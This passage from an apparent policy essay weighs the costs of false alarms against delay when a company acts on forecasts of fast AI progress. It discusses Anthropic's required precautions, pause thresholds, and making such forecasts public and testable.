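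The other risk is a false alarm, and how much harm it does depends on what the company has to do once it meets the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires it to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports for external review. It doesn't have to stop training. Acting on the forecast is the better choice for precautions like these. If the forecast is wrong, Anthropic will have spent money and staff time on precautions that would also be useful if AI progress were slower. If it waits and the forecast was right, it may need the logs and the security before they are ready.

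A long pause would be much more burdensome than the other precautions, so a false alarm would matter more. But waiting for a clear measurement would also do more harm if progress really were accelerating out of control. A government could require the less burdensome precautions on the basis of a forecast and set a stricter test for a pause, such as a continued rise in the pace of progress across several models. It would have to accept that this evidence might arrive only after several more models had helped to build their successors.

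The company sets its own expectations, a disadvantage that better measurement can't remove. Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR couldn't publish the details of the forecasts Anthropic showed it. Anthropic could make its expectations testable by publishing the slope it predicts for its index over the next six months and the range that would change its mind. It could then compare the prediction with its next models' scores.
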